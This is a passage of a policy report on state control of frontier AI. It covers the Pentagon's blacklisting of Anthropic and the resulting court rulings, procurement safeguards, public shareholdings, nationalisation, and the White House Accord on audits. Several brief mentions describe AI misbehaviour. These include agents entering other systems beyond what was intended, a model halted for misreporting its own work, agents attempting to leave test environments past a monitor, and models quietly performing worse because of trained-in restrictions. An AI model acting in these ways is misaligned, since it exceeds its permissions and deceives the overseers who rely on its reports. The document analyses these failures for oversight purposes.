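OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. In a leaked memo to his staff, Amodei dismissed the deal's "safety layer" as "safety theater", though OpenAI was a rival that had just taken his customer.

OpenAI later described its limits in a statement of principles published on 8 July. Its defence contracts rule out mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons systems, and high-stakes automated decisions, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). On paper, these limits cover both uses that Anthropic refused and add a third.

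The similarity is puzzling because the department had called such limits unacceptable. However, this is OpenAI's own summary, and much depends on the exact wording and on who decides whether a use is forbidden. The department gave up nothing if OpenAI's limits only repeat what the law already prohibits, but if they go further, it accepted from OpenAI what it had punished Anthropic for demanding. The department may also have trusted OpenAI more. At a hearing in May, the government's lawyer said the main issue with Anthropic was trust and warned of a "very real prospect of new red lines", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026).

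OpenAI's deal also shows that if other developers will do the work, one company's refusal leads the military to a different supplier but doesn't limit what it can do.

### Two courts and two laws

Anthropic challenged the two designations in different courts. In San Francisco, Judge Lin blocked the government's measures on 26 March while the case continued. On 8 April a federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, refused to suspend the designation under section 4713. According to MeriTalk, the court weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judges managing military procurement during a war. As a result, Anthropic could not sign new defence contracts in May, although Judge Lin had ruled in its favour.

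Both courts have since given full rulings, and they still point in different directions.

| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Whose conduct can create the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Court | Federal district court, San Francisco | D.C. Circuit |
| Ruling in 2026 | Unlawful (27 August) | Upheld, 2–1 (25 September) |
| Position in late November 2026 | Permanently blocked | In force; Anthropic has asked for a rehearing |

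Judge Lin held that section 3252 covers covert sabotage, not an open disagreement about contract terms. She also found that the government had punished Anthropic for its public criticism, which violated the First Amendment, and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. Her order protects Anthropic from both the designation and the President's directive, but it leaves the department free to choose another supplier.

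The D.C. Circuit decided the case under the broader law. Its majority accepted that Anthropic could not reach into a deployed model, but concluded that how it trains Claude could still constrain military operations, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the question was "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) also quotes the judges as having "no quarrel" with the San Francisco ruling, because the laws define the risk differently.

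Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that a supplier that openly enforces its own limits does not pose the kind of risk that lets the government blacklist it, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

The two rulings are compatible on the law but conflict on the facts. Judge Lin found that Anthropic's public statements had led to the punishment, while the majority in Washington found that only its refusal of a contract term had. Lin relied partly on a four-page justification in which the department complained of Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The majority's account explains why the department wanted Claude out of its systems, but not why Hegseth tried to stop military suppliers from doing any business with Anthropic, which looks much more like punishment.

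They also differ on procedure. Section 4713 normally entitles a company to notice and a chance to respond before the department excludes it. Anthropic got neither, and the majority called this harmless because hearing from the company would not have changed the secretary's mind. That reasoning weakens the test of accountability because it makes a hearing matter less the more firmly an official has decided in advance.

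On 13 October, Anthropic asked the appeals court to reconsider its ruling. It argued that the ruling turns a law about hostile foreign actors into one that "presumptively reaches every government contractor" (The Vanguard USA, *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*). The administration opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*) thinks the full court will probably rehear the case because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018, but three cases are weak evidence for a prediction.

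In the meantime, the department can keep Claude out of its systems and contracts. According to Mondaq's summary, contractors need to remove it only when a contracting officer tells them to in writing. Civilian agencies can still buy it.

### Who should set the limits

The case for the department starts with democracy. Voters choose the President, Congress funds the armed forces and writes the laws that bind them, and nobody elected Anthropic. Amodei accepts that the department, "not private companies, makes military decisions". *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), written for the America First Policy Institute, a pro-Trump think tank, adds a practical argument that Judge Lin paid too little attention to the uncertainty that arises when a critical supplier keeps control over lawful military uses. Even an early Lawfare article that found serious legal faults in the designation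 accepted that Claude raised some worrying questions about a vendor's reliability.

The case for Anthropic is that the right to decide military policy does not include a right to any particular company's help. An engineering firm may decline to build a bridge it thinks will fall down, even if building it would be legal. The argument is stronger where the law is out of date, because "all lawful uses" then covers practices that legislators never considered. At least at first, the department also decides for itself what is lawful, and it may do so in secret.

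Many people judge this dispute by which side they trust. They can test that judgment by asking whether they would accept the same rule if they trusted the other side instead.

| Rule | If the government is the untrustworthy side | If the company is the untrustworthy side |
|---|---|---|
| The supplier must accept all lawful uses | Officials who stretch the law face no refusal from suppliers | The company can't limit uses openly, but could still build in hidden limits |
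| The supplier may change its limits at any time | The company can stop helping with an abuse | The company can desert the military in a crisis, or raise its price |
| The supplier may refuse before signing, and the buyer may go elsewhere | An abuse needs at least one willing supplier | The buyer knows the limits before it relies on the product |

If Anthropic can refuse, so can a company whose owner sympathises with an enemy or wants a favour from the President, and it would be dangerous for that owner to have a right to change the terms during a war. But if officials can ruin any supplier that refuses, they remove one of the few obstacles to an administration that wants to watch its political opponents and has lawyers willing to approve it.

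The last rule in the table is the least dangerous whichever side proves untrustworthy. It would let Anthropic keep its two limits and let the department drop Claude, including from contractors' military work, but would not allow a boycott of the whole company. Amodei had offered to help the department move to another supplier. At the May hearing, Anthropic's lawyer said the government could simply stop doing business with a company it did not trust.

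The rule works only if the buyer can see the limits, and the department's concern about this is reasonable. Anyone can read a usage policy, but a restriction from training may show up only when the model refuses a task or performs it worse without any indication. The department and its contractors test each new model before they use it, and Judge Lin noted that nothing in the record explained why this was not enough. Such tests can miss rare behaviour, though, so a contract should require the supplier to disclose any restrictions it has trained into the model.

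Neither side's argument supports leaving the two disputed uses to a contract. Congress could pass a law on when the military may use AI to monitor Americans or select targets, and it would bind every agency and supplier. OpenAI says it supports legislation on the highest-risk military uses.

### Dependence in civilian government

As of April 2026, US federal agencies had reported 3,611 uses of AI. This count shows how widely AI has spread but is a poor measure of how much agencies depend on it, because a seldom-used chatbot and a system that sorts benefit claims each count as one use. Dependence is better judged by how long an agency could manage without a product and how quickly it could find a replacement.

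The President's order to stop using Claude was an unplanned test of how easily agencies could drop an AI supplier. The Office of Personnel Management blocked Claude immediately, and the Treasury stopped offering it within about a week. Three days after the order, staff at the Department of Health and Human Services were told to "understand dependencies and identify potential alternatives", which suggests the department did not already know how much it relied on Claude.

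The military took much longer. In early March the Pentagon's chief information officer gave its offices 180 days, until the start of September, to remove Anthropic's products. Officials were still finishing the job on 11 September (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). The migration was fast-tracked, the Pentagon is one of the world's richest customers, and several other suppliers were eager to help. During the phase-out, the military also used Claude to support operations in the Iran war, according to Freedom Bunker's article.

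Even a cooperative supplier's safeguards can get in a civilian agency's way. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which had safeguards meant for the general public and refused some of the agency's prompts. The agency needed Anthropic's help to remove those safeguards. Anthropic worked with the agency and its partners to fix the problem, and nothing in the court record suggests bad faith.

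### Contract terms that preserve a choice

Agencies can limit these risks if they negotiate before they depend on the product. An agency should have **portability**, the ability to move its data, instructions and connections to a rival's system. It should also own a set of test tasks drawn from its real work. Two models can behave differently when given the same instructions, so without these tests the agency would not know whether a replacement is good enough.

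Using several suppliers protects an agency only if they are unlikely to fail together. Suppose each of two suppliers has about a 10 per cent chance of becoming unavailable in a given year. If the causes are unrelated, the chance of losing both is about 1 per cent. If half of each supplier's risk comes from a shared cause, such as a government order that covers both, the chance rises to about 5 per cent. A foreign government with two American suppliers faces this kind of shared risk, as the June 2026 export-control directive showed. Similar limits on use can also be a shared cause, since a military that left Anthropic over its limits might later have the same dispute with OpenAI.

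A **state-held copy of the weights** would let an agency keep running a model after a dispute with its supplier. The Pentagon already had much of this protection, because Anthropic could not access, alter or shut down a version of Claude running on Pentagon systems. The agency would also need computers powerful enough to run the model, good protection against theft, and a licence that outlasts the contract. Even then, the copy would slowly go out of date. Claude models can't be updated like ordinary software, so an improved version is a new model, which only Anthropic can supply.

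Business Law Today's *When Deft Hands Are Needed* argues that the Pentagon had a coherent published strategy for acquiring intellectual property rights in military AI systems, but undermined it with threats and punitive measures. Such rights are much easier to obtain while a supplier still hopes to win the contract.

**Notice before withdrawal** should last at least as long as the agency would need to replace the system. If replacement takes seven months and the supplier must give only 30 days' notice, the agency could go six months without a working system. The notice requirement should cover complete withdrawal, routine retirement of old models, and changes to the terms of use. European rules for buying sovereign cloud services also aim to reduce this kind of dependence on suppliers.

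All these terms cost money, and a small agency has little bargaining power over a company worth almost $2 trillion. Agencies can get better terms by buying together. They did this in August 2025, when the General Services Administration (GSA), the government's central purchasing agency, agreed to make Claude available to all three branches of government. But central purchasing also makes it easier to cut everyone off at once. On the day of the President's directive, the GSA announced that it would immediately suspend every Anthropic model on its shared AI platform.

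## Public shareholdings, joint projects and nationalisation

A government can also own part or all of a developer. In most companies, shareholders elect the directors and vote on a few major matters such as mergers. The directors appoint the managers and approve big budgets, and the managers decide what to train, when to release it and who may use it. An ordinary shareholder is therefore two steps away from these decisions. The table lists the forms of public ownership in rough order of the control they give.

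| Form | What the state gets | Reach over training, release and access |
|---|---|---|
| Non-voting stake | A share of the profits | None |
| Warrants | The right to buy shares later at a fixed price | None, unless one of these decisions triggers the warrants and so costs other shareholders money |
| Voting stake | Votes on directors and mergers | Indirect; a small stake seldom changes the board, while a majority can replace it |
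| Board seat | Board papers and one director's vote | A say in large training budgets, and in any release or access policy that comes to the board |
| Golden share | A veto over decisions named in the company's charter | Whichever of the three the charter names, but only to stop them |
| Jointly run project | A role in running the work, fixed by agreement | All three for the government that leads; often only consultation for the others |
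| Full nationalisation | Ownership and the right to appoint managers | All three, including the power to order a training run |

### Why one share can outweigh fifty

Suppose a developer has 1,000 shares and pays out $10 billion a year in dividends. A government with 50 ordinary shares, or 5 per cent, receives $500 million a year. But shareholders usually have no vote on whether a release goes ahead. Even if they did, the government could stop one only if the holders of another 451 shares, nearly half of the rest, voted with it.

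Now suppose the government has a single golden share and, under the company's charter, no model above a set capability may go on sale without the government's consent. The government receives only $10 million a year, but it can block the release of such a model on its own.

A golden share lets its holder veto only the decisions that the company's charter covers. If the charter mentions only sales, the company can still use the model internally. A veto also can't make a company do safety research it doesn't want to do. Without a right to see test results, the holder wouldn't know what it was vetoing, and the golden share would be as weak as the uninformed veto in Aghion and Tirole's model.

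### Terms already agreed

The best-documented American stake is in the chipmaker Intel. In August 2025 the Commerce Department agreed to pay Intel about $8.9 billion, most of it in grants already promised, for up to 433 million shares, roughly a tenth of the company. Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025), a filing with the US securities regulator, gives the terms. The department must vote for the board's nominees and proposals, except where the law forbids it or where a vote threatens the agreement or Intel's relationship with the government. The government has no board seat or special right to information, according to a company statement quoted in OPB's *Intel agrees to give US government $8.9B stake in its company* (2025).

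Two days before the deal, Fortune (2025) reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had said the shares would have no votes. The final terms are better for Intel's management than non-voting shares would have been. If 10 per cent of the votes must support the board, shareholders who oppose it need about 56 per cent of the remaining votes to win. Intel warned investors in a filing that the arrangement would reduce their influence over the choice of directors.

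The warrants are the only part of the deal aimed at a particular business decision. They let the government buy another 240.5 million shares at $20 each, but only if Intel's holding in its foundry business, which makes chips for other companies, falls below 51 per cent within five years. If the share price were $100, the government could pay $4.8 billion for shares worth $24 billion, at the other shareholders' expense. An AI developer could give the government similar warrants, usable only if the developer released a model before outside testers had finished. That would make a hasty release expensive without an official having to forbid it, although the developer might go ahead anyway if it expected to earn more from the release than the warrants would cost.

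The Intel stake has done very well as an investment. It was worth more than $50 billion by May 2026, and President Trump said he "should have asked for more", according to Malay Mail (2026). But the government lost roughly $10 billion on General Motors, after putting in nearly $50 billion during the 2008 financial crisis for about 60 per cent of the company.

US Steel is the better precedent for control. When Japan's Nippon Steel bought the company in 2025, the Trump administration demanded a golden share and the right to name a board member as conditions of the merger, Fortune (2025) reported. Lutnick listed decisions that need consent, including moving the headquarters out of Pittsburgh and shifting production abroad. The administration could insist on these terms because it could have blocked the merger. A frontier developer that needs no such approval has less reason to accept such terms.

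China has used "special management shares" to combine small stakes with board seats. In 2021 Reuters reported, from company records, that a state-backed firm had bought 1 per cent of a ByteDance subsidiary and that a government official had joined its three-member board. The subsidiary held licences for ByteDance's Chinese video and news services. State investors took a similar stake in a subsidiary of Weibo, a social media company. ByteDance also develops AI models, but the 2021 reports were about control of media content and don't establish that the director has any say over training or releasing a model. China's main power over releases is still the registration system, which applies whether or not the state owns shares.

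### Stakes under discussion

On 2 July 2026 the Financial Times reported "early conversations" about giving the US government 5 per cent of OpenAI, worth about $42.6 billion at the company's March valuation, but no government has agreed to take a stake. Under the plan, other leading American developers would hand over similar stakes to a fund like the Alaska Permanent Fund, which invests that state's oil wealth and pays dividends. *OpenAI in talks to give Trump administration a 5% stake* (Ziady, 2026) reports that the deal might need an act of Congress. The press accounts mention no veto or board seat, so on those terms the US government would gain money from OpenAI's releases but no power over them.

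Altman first pitched a stake in OpenAI to the administration in early 2025, according to CNBC reporting cited in *OpenAI proposes 5% stake for US government amid Washington pressure* (Avcioglu, 2026). A person familiar with the matter told Reuters in July that Anthropic had held no such talks. When TIME asked Trump in the autumn whether the government might take stakes in the two companies, he replied "I might", according to CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic*.

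Senator Bernie Sanders's American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act, announced in June, would go much further. It would impose a one-time 50 per cent tax on the largest AI companies, payable in shares, and put the shares in a public fund with voting rights and board seats (Lichtenberg, 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time*). With half the votes, the fund could block any shareholder resolution, and with a few allies it could choose most of the directors. It could then influence training and access as well as release.

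The new Democratic majorities in Congress may improve the prospects for a public stake in AI companies, but some Democrats are more worried about having to bail them out. Common Dreams' *'We Cannot Let History Repeat Itself'* described a draft resolution, not yet introduced in late October, under which Congress would refuse extra funds to firms facing collapse because of a crisis in the AI market.

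India's case is also a proposal. The government may take 1 to 2 per cent of Sarvam AI, a start-up that builds models for Indian languages, through instruments that convert into shares. Free Press Journal's *Centre May Take 1-2% Stake In AI Startup Sarvam* linked the plan to a funding round that valued the company at $1.5 billion, so the stake would be worth $15 million to $30 million. In *Sarvam open to govt owning stake in frontier model firms*, Das reports that co-founder Pratyush Kumar has said the company is open to the government owning a stake.

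The government would get this stake in return for computing power. It covers up to 40 per cent of the cost of chips for the companies it has selected, according to Raj's *What Centre's proposed stake in Sarvam means for India's AI ambitions*, and it has allocated 4,096 Nvidia H100 chips to Sarvam. The government would affect what Sarvam can train far more by refusing the next allocation than by using 1 per cent of the votes. Britain is also trying to build up domestic companies with public investment, through its Sovereign AI Fund.

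### A project run by governments and companies

In his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted that the United States would have some form of government project to build artificial general intelligence by 2027 or 2028. He argued that no start-up could be trusted to protect such a system from Chinese spies or to decide how to use it. He thought the companies might work for the government much as Boeing and Lockheed Martin do, perhaps in a joint venture with cloud providers, and did not expect it to seize them. By early December 2026 the government had intervened in several model releases but was not running a training project.

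Belfield (2024) sets out a more detailed plan in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. He proposes a partnership between the US government, its democratic allies and the leading Western companies. His model is the F-35 fighter programme, which the United States developed with Lockheed Martin and allied countries. Allies that contributed more got more technology and earlier access. He notes that the programme is notorious for delays and cost overruns.

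The partners would order the next generation of chips in advance, build one large cluster in the United States and train a model on it under strict security. If this pilot succeeded, they would build a bigger cluster every year or two. Eventually chipmakers would sell their best chips first, or only, to the partnership. Private developers could then join the partnership, build on its models or train smaller ones of their own.

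Belfield compares this allied project with private projects and with a project run by one state. He ranks it first for legitimacy, safety, peacefulness, avoiding rivalry and resisting misuse, second for security, and last for feasibility. These rankings are his own judgements, and the low feasibility matters because the project can deliver its other advantages only if it gets started.

The security case for state involvement is fairly strong. RAND researchers have defined five levels of protection for model weights, and Belfield wrote in 2024 that no company had reached the third, which should stop most criminal gangs and disloyal employees. States have long experience of vetting staff and guarding secret sites. Such measures would slow research and reduce recruitment, because many engineers would not accept intrusive background checks or work in windowless rooms without their phones.

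The partnership would also end the race between its own members, who could spend more time on testing if they were well ahead of everyone else. It is less certain to ease the race with China. Belfield thinks a joint project would look less threatening to other states than one run by the United States alone, because a leader would struggle to get several governments to agree to a surprise attack. But he also favours keeping advanced chips from China, and Chinese leaders could reasonably see an alliance with that policy as a threat.

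Legitimacy depends on who decides. Belfield expects the US government to make the final decisions and to notify or consult its allies, which falls short of agency as this report defines it. Allies could still bargain before joining and threaten to leave. They have leverage because the Dutch company ASML makes essential chipmaking machines and Taiwan's TSMC makes most of the advanced chips. They would also need to negotiate how they access the model. An ally could keep running it after a dispute if licensed bodies in each country held the weights, but if allies could reach it only through an interface in America, Washington could cut them off, as the June 2026 directive did to every foreign user of Fable 5.

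The main objection is that the partnership would concentrate power. Belfield concedes that it could reduce the number of frontier projects from perhaps four to one, although he points out that the cost of training is already reducing the number. With only one project, outsiders could not compare its decisions with a rival's, as they could in August 2026 when they could ask why Anthropic carried on after OpenAI paused. A single project might also commit everyone to the wrong technical approach, whereas competing firms try different ones.

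Secrecy would further weaken outside checks. An employee who reveals a fault in a commercial model may have legal protection, but one who does so in a classified project may go to prison. Officials can also mislead themselves when few people are allowed to question the evidence. Belfield's examples are the "bomber gap" and "missile gap", Cold War panics in America about Soviet forces that secrecy helped create. He recommends whistleblower protection and oversight by Congress and the courts. Any government that joined such a project should want both in place before the first training run, because the project's managers would have little reason to add them later.

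### Full nationalisation

Calls for outright public ownership grew during 2026. In June Alex Karp, who runs the defence software company Palantir, warned other executives that supporters of nationalising the laboratories had momentum. In October *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, by the journalist Spencer Ackerman (2026), compared AI to a weapon of mass destruction that should not be left to oligarchs. Responding to Sanders's bill, David Sacks said that nationalisation would speed up a "corporate-government fusion" and could end in a Chinese-style system of social control.

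Cost is the most immediate obstacle to nationalisation. The US Constitution requires the government to pay fair compensation for property it takes. Anthropic is valued at almost $2 trillion and OpenAI was seeking a valuation of $1.4 trillion, so buying both would cost about $3.4 trillion. Belfield thinks nationalisation is very unlikely because of this cost, because the companies would fight it in court, and because the government has little recent practice in running large enterprises. Thierer's objection to government control, in his R Street Institute paper, applies most strongly to nationalisation, since officials would choose the technical direction themselves.

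A government that bought an AI company could still lose much of what it paid for. In Hindustan Times' *Should the government own a piece of AI companies?*, Harish Mehta, a founder of India's software industry association, says that a model's real value lies in the researchers who keep improving it, and that they can leave. If they did, the state would still own the weights and data centres but might not be able to build the next model.

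Ministers would depend on a nationalised laboratory's own engineers for information, so the laboratory would still need outside testers. It might be harder to inspect than a private one, because the government would be investigating itself. Countries that host no frontier developer cannot nationalise one, since seizing a local sales office or data centre would not give them control of a company in California.

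### Owner, customer and regulator

Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) points out that a government with a stake in a developer has a financial reason to help it grow. If blocking a dangerous release reduced a developer's value by $20 billion, a government with a 5 per cent stake would lose $1 billion, and one with 50 per cent would lose $10 billion. Officials who count that loss would be slower to block the release. With ordinary shares, a stake large enough to give control therefore also creates the strongest temptation not to use that control. A golden share avoids this problem, because the single share in the earlier example would lose only $20 million.

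Taxes already give governments a financial interest in profitable companies, and next to the US federal rate of 21 per cent of profits, an extra 5 per cent looks modest. But taxes apply to rival companies alike, whereas a stake in one company gives the government a reason to favour it. If Washington had owned part of OpenAI during the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, it would have been attacking the main competitor of a company it partly owned. Equal stakes in all the large developers, as Altman suggests, would remove the reason to favour one over another, but the government would still have a reason to protect them all from newcomers.

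Customers may respond to the conflict before any official acts on it. One critic told Fortune (2025) that companies might buy Intel's chips to please Trump, and end up with inferior ones. Buyers abroad might instead avoid Intel's chips. Intel, which earned 76 per cent of its 2024 revenue outside the United States, told investors that government ownership could expose it to extra restrictions in other countries. A foreign ministry that already worries about an American "kill switch" would probably worry more if the US government were also a shareholder.

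Companies can benefit from the conflict too. In *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, Kalash (2026) warns that a small public stake could serve as "political insurance", cheaper for a developer than strict regulation or a competition case. He proposes putting the shares in a separate public fund, outside any ministry that regulates or buys AI. The fund's votes would be capped or suspended, and any directors it appointed would be independent and have a narrow financial role. The companies would get no exemption from competition or liability law, no preference in procurement and no automatic rescue.

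Hill and Menke, in *El fondo soberano que Estados Unidos necesita*, also want a separate trust to manage the shares, but their concern is financial. They estimate that 5 per cent of six large companies would be worth about $800 billion. They want a permanent fund that spends only its returns, as Norway's does, because they expect the capital in Altman's version to be spent.

A separate fund would keep the regulator from also managing the shares. It would do less to protect the regulator from a president or Congress that wants the fund to grow. Voters would want this too if the fund paid every citizen a yearly dividend. Capping the fund's votes also means it cannot influence a model's release. Kalash accepts this because he wants safety rules to come from general laws enforced by independent regulators and courts.

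A safety regulator could hold a golden share alongside such a fund, and the executive might negotiate the share with a company while Congress was still debating a law. It would bind the company wherever it operated and could cover internal use, which most current rules leave out. But it would bind only companies that had agreed to it, and the terms might differ between them. A statute like the one Amodei proposes would apply to every frontier developer in the country, including those not yet founded.

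## Standards and audits, and how oversight can stay independent of industry

Even when a law prohibits unacceptable risk, someone still has to decide which tests a model must take and what result counts as a failure. Standards supply that detail, and auditors check whether a company has met them. AI companies are heavily involved in both jobs because few people outside them know enough to write the tests or judge the results. Governments need that knowledge, but they also need to stop the industry from judging its own compliance.

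### How a standard gains force

Standards are voluntary at first, and the committees that draft them usually include many people who work for companies that will have to apply them. In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, CAISI's parent institute, publishes voluntary AI guidance. In Europe, two private bodies, CEN and CENELEC, are writing standards for the AI Act at the European Commission's request. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against business lobbying, reported in *Bias baked in* (2025) that more than half the members of their joint AI committee came from companies or consultancies.

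A standard gains force when someone with power refers to it. Legislators can copy it into a statute. EU law more often uses a "presumption of conformity". If a company follows a standard that the Commission has formally recognised, regulators must presume that it complies with the law unless they can show otherwise. American courts can use a standard too, because a jury deciding whether a developer took reasonable care may ask what careful companies in the industry do. Large customers and insurers can also refuse to deal with a company that ignores the standard.

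Someone then has to check whether the company meets the standard. The company may declare that it complies, or an outside auditor or public inspector may examine it. In older industries, accreditors also check the auditors. A weak step anywhere can undo the others, since even a careful auditor will find nothing wrong if the standard is lax.

### The White House Accord, layer by layer

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The one-page accord has four layers, which The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes in full.

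The first layer is **internal controls**. During training and deployment, each company is to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, meaning how well their behaviour matches what the developer intends. The Accord names cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and it covers models that hack or enter technical systems in unintended ways, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face. It does not mention models that misreport their own work, one of the faults that stopped GPT-6.1 Astra, so each company would decide whether to treat that as a matter of alignment.

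An **internal team** then checks that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems. The Accord does not specify whom this team answers to. If the manager in charge of a launch also decides the team's pay and promotions, its members will find it hard to delay that launch.

The external auditor or evaluator assesses "whether the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended". In practice, the auditor will probably judge them against the company's own intentions. Suppose a developer expects a monitor to catch a third of its agents' attempts to leave a test environment, and it does. An auditor could truthfully report that the control operates as intended, although two-thirds of the attempts succeed. To reach the more important conclusion, that a third is too low, the auditor would need a standard from outside the company.

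The last layer is an **independent committee of the board**, which receives reports from both the internal team and the auditor and makes sure the company addresses their findings. This committee may have more legal effect than it appears to, because in Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, shareholders can sue directors who fail to set up a system for monitoring a central risk or who ignore its warnings. A Delaware court let such a case against Boeing's directors proceed in 2021, partly because the board had no committee responsible for aircraft safety, and the parties settled for $237.5 million. Directors who have read an auditor's warning can't later claim they were unaware of the problem. However, these lawsuits protect the company and its shareholders, and they come after the damage has occurred.

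A National Law Review article reports that no federal agency supervises compliance with the Accord and that there is no penalty for a breach. It adds that the Accord sets no qualifications for auditors and no test of their independence, and that the companies do not have to publish the audit reports. Business Standard's *US AI accord* also reports that there is no common testing method, though the companies have agreed to meet regularly to develop standards.

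People who sell audits have noticed these gaps. Avani Desai runs Schellman, a firm that offers AI assurance, so she would gain from stricter rules about who may do the work. In *Schellman CEO* (2026), she describes an evaluator that accepts a narrow scope and issues a favourable report, which customers mistake for an endorsement of the whole system. She also warns about firms that audit controls they helped to design. In *I audit tech companies for a living* (Federal News Network, 2026), an auditor worries that careless auditors will undercut careful ones. That seems likely, because a thorough audit costs more to carry out and is more likely to produce a result the client dislikes.

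The Accord has defenders outside the industry. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, calls it a positive step in many ways but notes that it leaves questions unanswered. The National Law Review article suggests that the Accord may matter more as a model for future regulation than it does now, because a duty to have effective, independently tested controls could outlast rules about how to build a particular kind of model. The signatories themselves wrote that it may "make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

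The AI Central newsletter article *Incumbent Advantage* takes that sentence as evidence of capture. It argues that the six companies already have everything the four layers require, so a law based on the Accord would cost them little and their smaller rivals a great deal. AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* also reported that the companies were already taking some of the steps or had promised to. If so, the Accord itself has changed little and fails the test of effect for those steps.

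### What the signatories have done since

The Accord had no deadlines for nine weeks. On 3 December, administration officials met the companies and announced some deadlines, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

| Date | What the companies agreed to |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a process for putting internal controls in place, including controls on unexpected access to other systems |
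| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | "Aim to" have an independent board committee meet to review compliance |

The deadlines are progress because outsiders can now see whether a company is late. But each company will hire its auditor up to a month before it must have minimum standards for the auditor to apply. It could choose an auditor first and then agree with that auditor on what counts as a pass. CNA's account of the meeting names no auditor and mentions no consequence for missing a deadline.

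The government's own review will come slightly later. On 4 October the President announced a Super Intelligence Force, a group of senior officials who are to report within 120 days on the risks and opportunities of AI, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). That gives them until about 1 February 2027. The Force could use the report to propose a standard or name an agency to receive the audits.

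### Whether a public promise binds

Trump called the Accord "morally binding". It may also have slight legal force, because the companies made their promises in public. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, can act against companies that deceive their customers, even without an AI statute. To prove deception, it must show that a statement or omission was likely to mislead reasonable consumers and that it mattered to their choices.

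The FTC would have a simple case against a developer that falsely told customers an independent auditor had approved its controls. Disproving a claim that the controls are "robust" would be much harder. The December deadlines help because they turn general language into statements that are true or false by a certain day.

This is also the part of AI enforcement that the FTC has kept. Holland & Knight's *A Look At The FTC's Current Approach To AI Regulation* reports that the FTC has cut back cases about what AI products can do but still pursues companies that make false statements about them. Zweifel-Keegan's *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem* argues that companies are liable under consumer protection law for what their autonomous agents do. On 30 September, the day after the signing, the FTC confirmed that it was investigating several AI companies for possible deception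 or harm to consumers.

The process is slow, though. The FTC generally can't fine a company for a first deceptive statement. It has to obtain an order first, and can then fine the company for breaking it. In 2011 it accused Facebook of breaking its privacy promises. It finalised an order in 2012, and in 2019 it imposed a $5 billion penalty for violating that order. In eight years, frontier developers will have replaced their models many times.

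The FTC also might not act against companies the President favours. Lina Khan, who chaired it under President Biden, said that people should take reports of its investigation "with a huge grain of salt", because her successor has said that the President alone decides what the agency does, according to ABC News' *Former FTC Chair Khan dismisses 'constitution' signed by AI leaders to self-police* (2026). A law against deception also punishes companies for breaking voluntary safety commitments, so the legally safest course is to promise less.

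### Audits with a law behind them

Illinois has gone further than the Accord with SB 315, which will require annual independent audits from 2028. The companies that signed the Accord will then face a compulsory version of its third layer. Yearly audits suit a company's procedures better than its products, since an audit finished in January cannot cover a model whose training begins in March. Auditors could therefore check whether the company follows its own procedure for every new model and sample a few releases, much as financial auditors sample transactions.

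The California bill SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would have let the state's attorney general license private bodies to certify AI models. Certification would have been voluntary, but developers would have had a reason to seek it, because a certificate gave them some protection against lawsuits over injuries. The scheme's weakness is that the private bodies would compete for the developers' business, and the easiest way to win business is to be lenient. The attorney general could revoke a lenient body's licence, but would need staff able to recognise leniency. People harmed by a certified model would also find it harder to win compensation, even if the certifier had made a mistake.

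AB 1405, another California bill from 2025, proposed a public register of AI auditors, where people could also report an auditor's misconduct. A public body could choose auditors from such a register, and bad ones could be removed from it, but being listed doesn't show that an auditor is competent.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is the most developed example of co-regulation. Independent experts appointed by the Commission led the drafting, with comments from about 1,000 participants, and the Commission published the code in July 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign, though it signed the White House Accord a year later.

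Signing the code is voluntary, but the AI Act's duties apply whether or not a company signs. Signatories can show that they meet these duties by following the code, while other companies must show the Commission some other adequate method. For each model with systemic risk, signatories must send the Commission a report describing their tests and safeguards. They must also bring in qualified independent evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they have searched for an evaluator and can't find one. The second exception could apply often if there are few qualified evaluators. When a developer does hire an evaluator, it still chooses which one.

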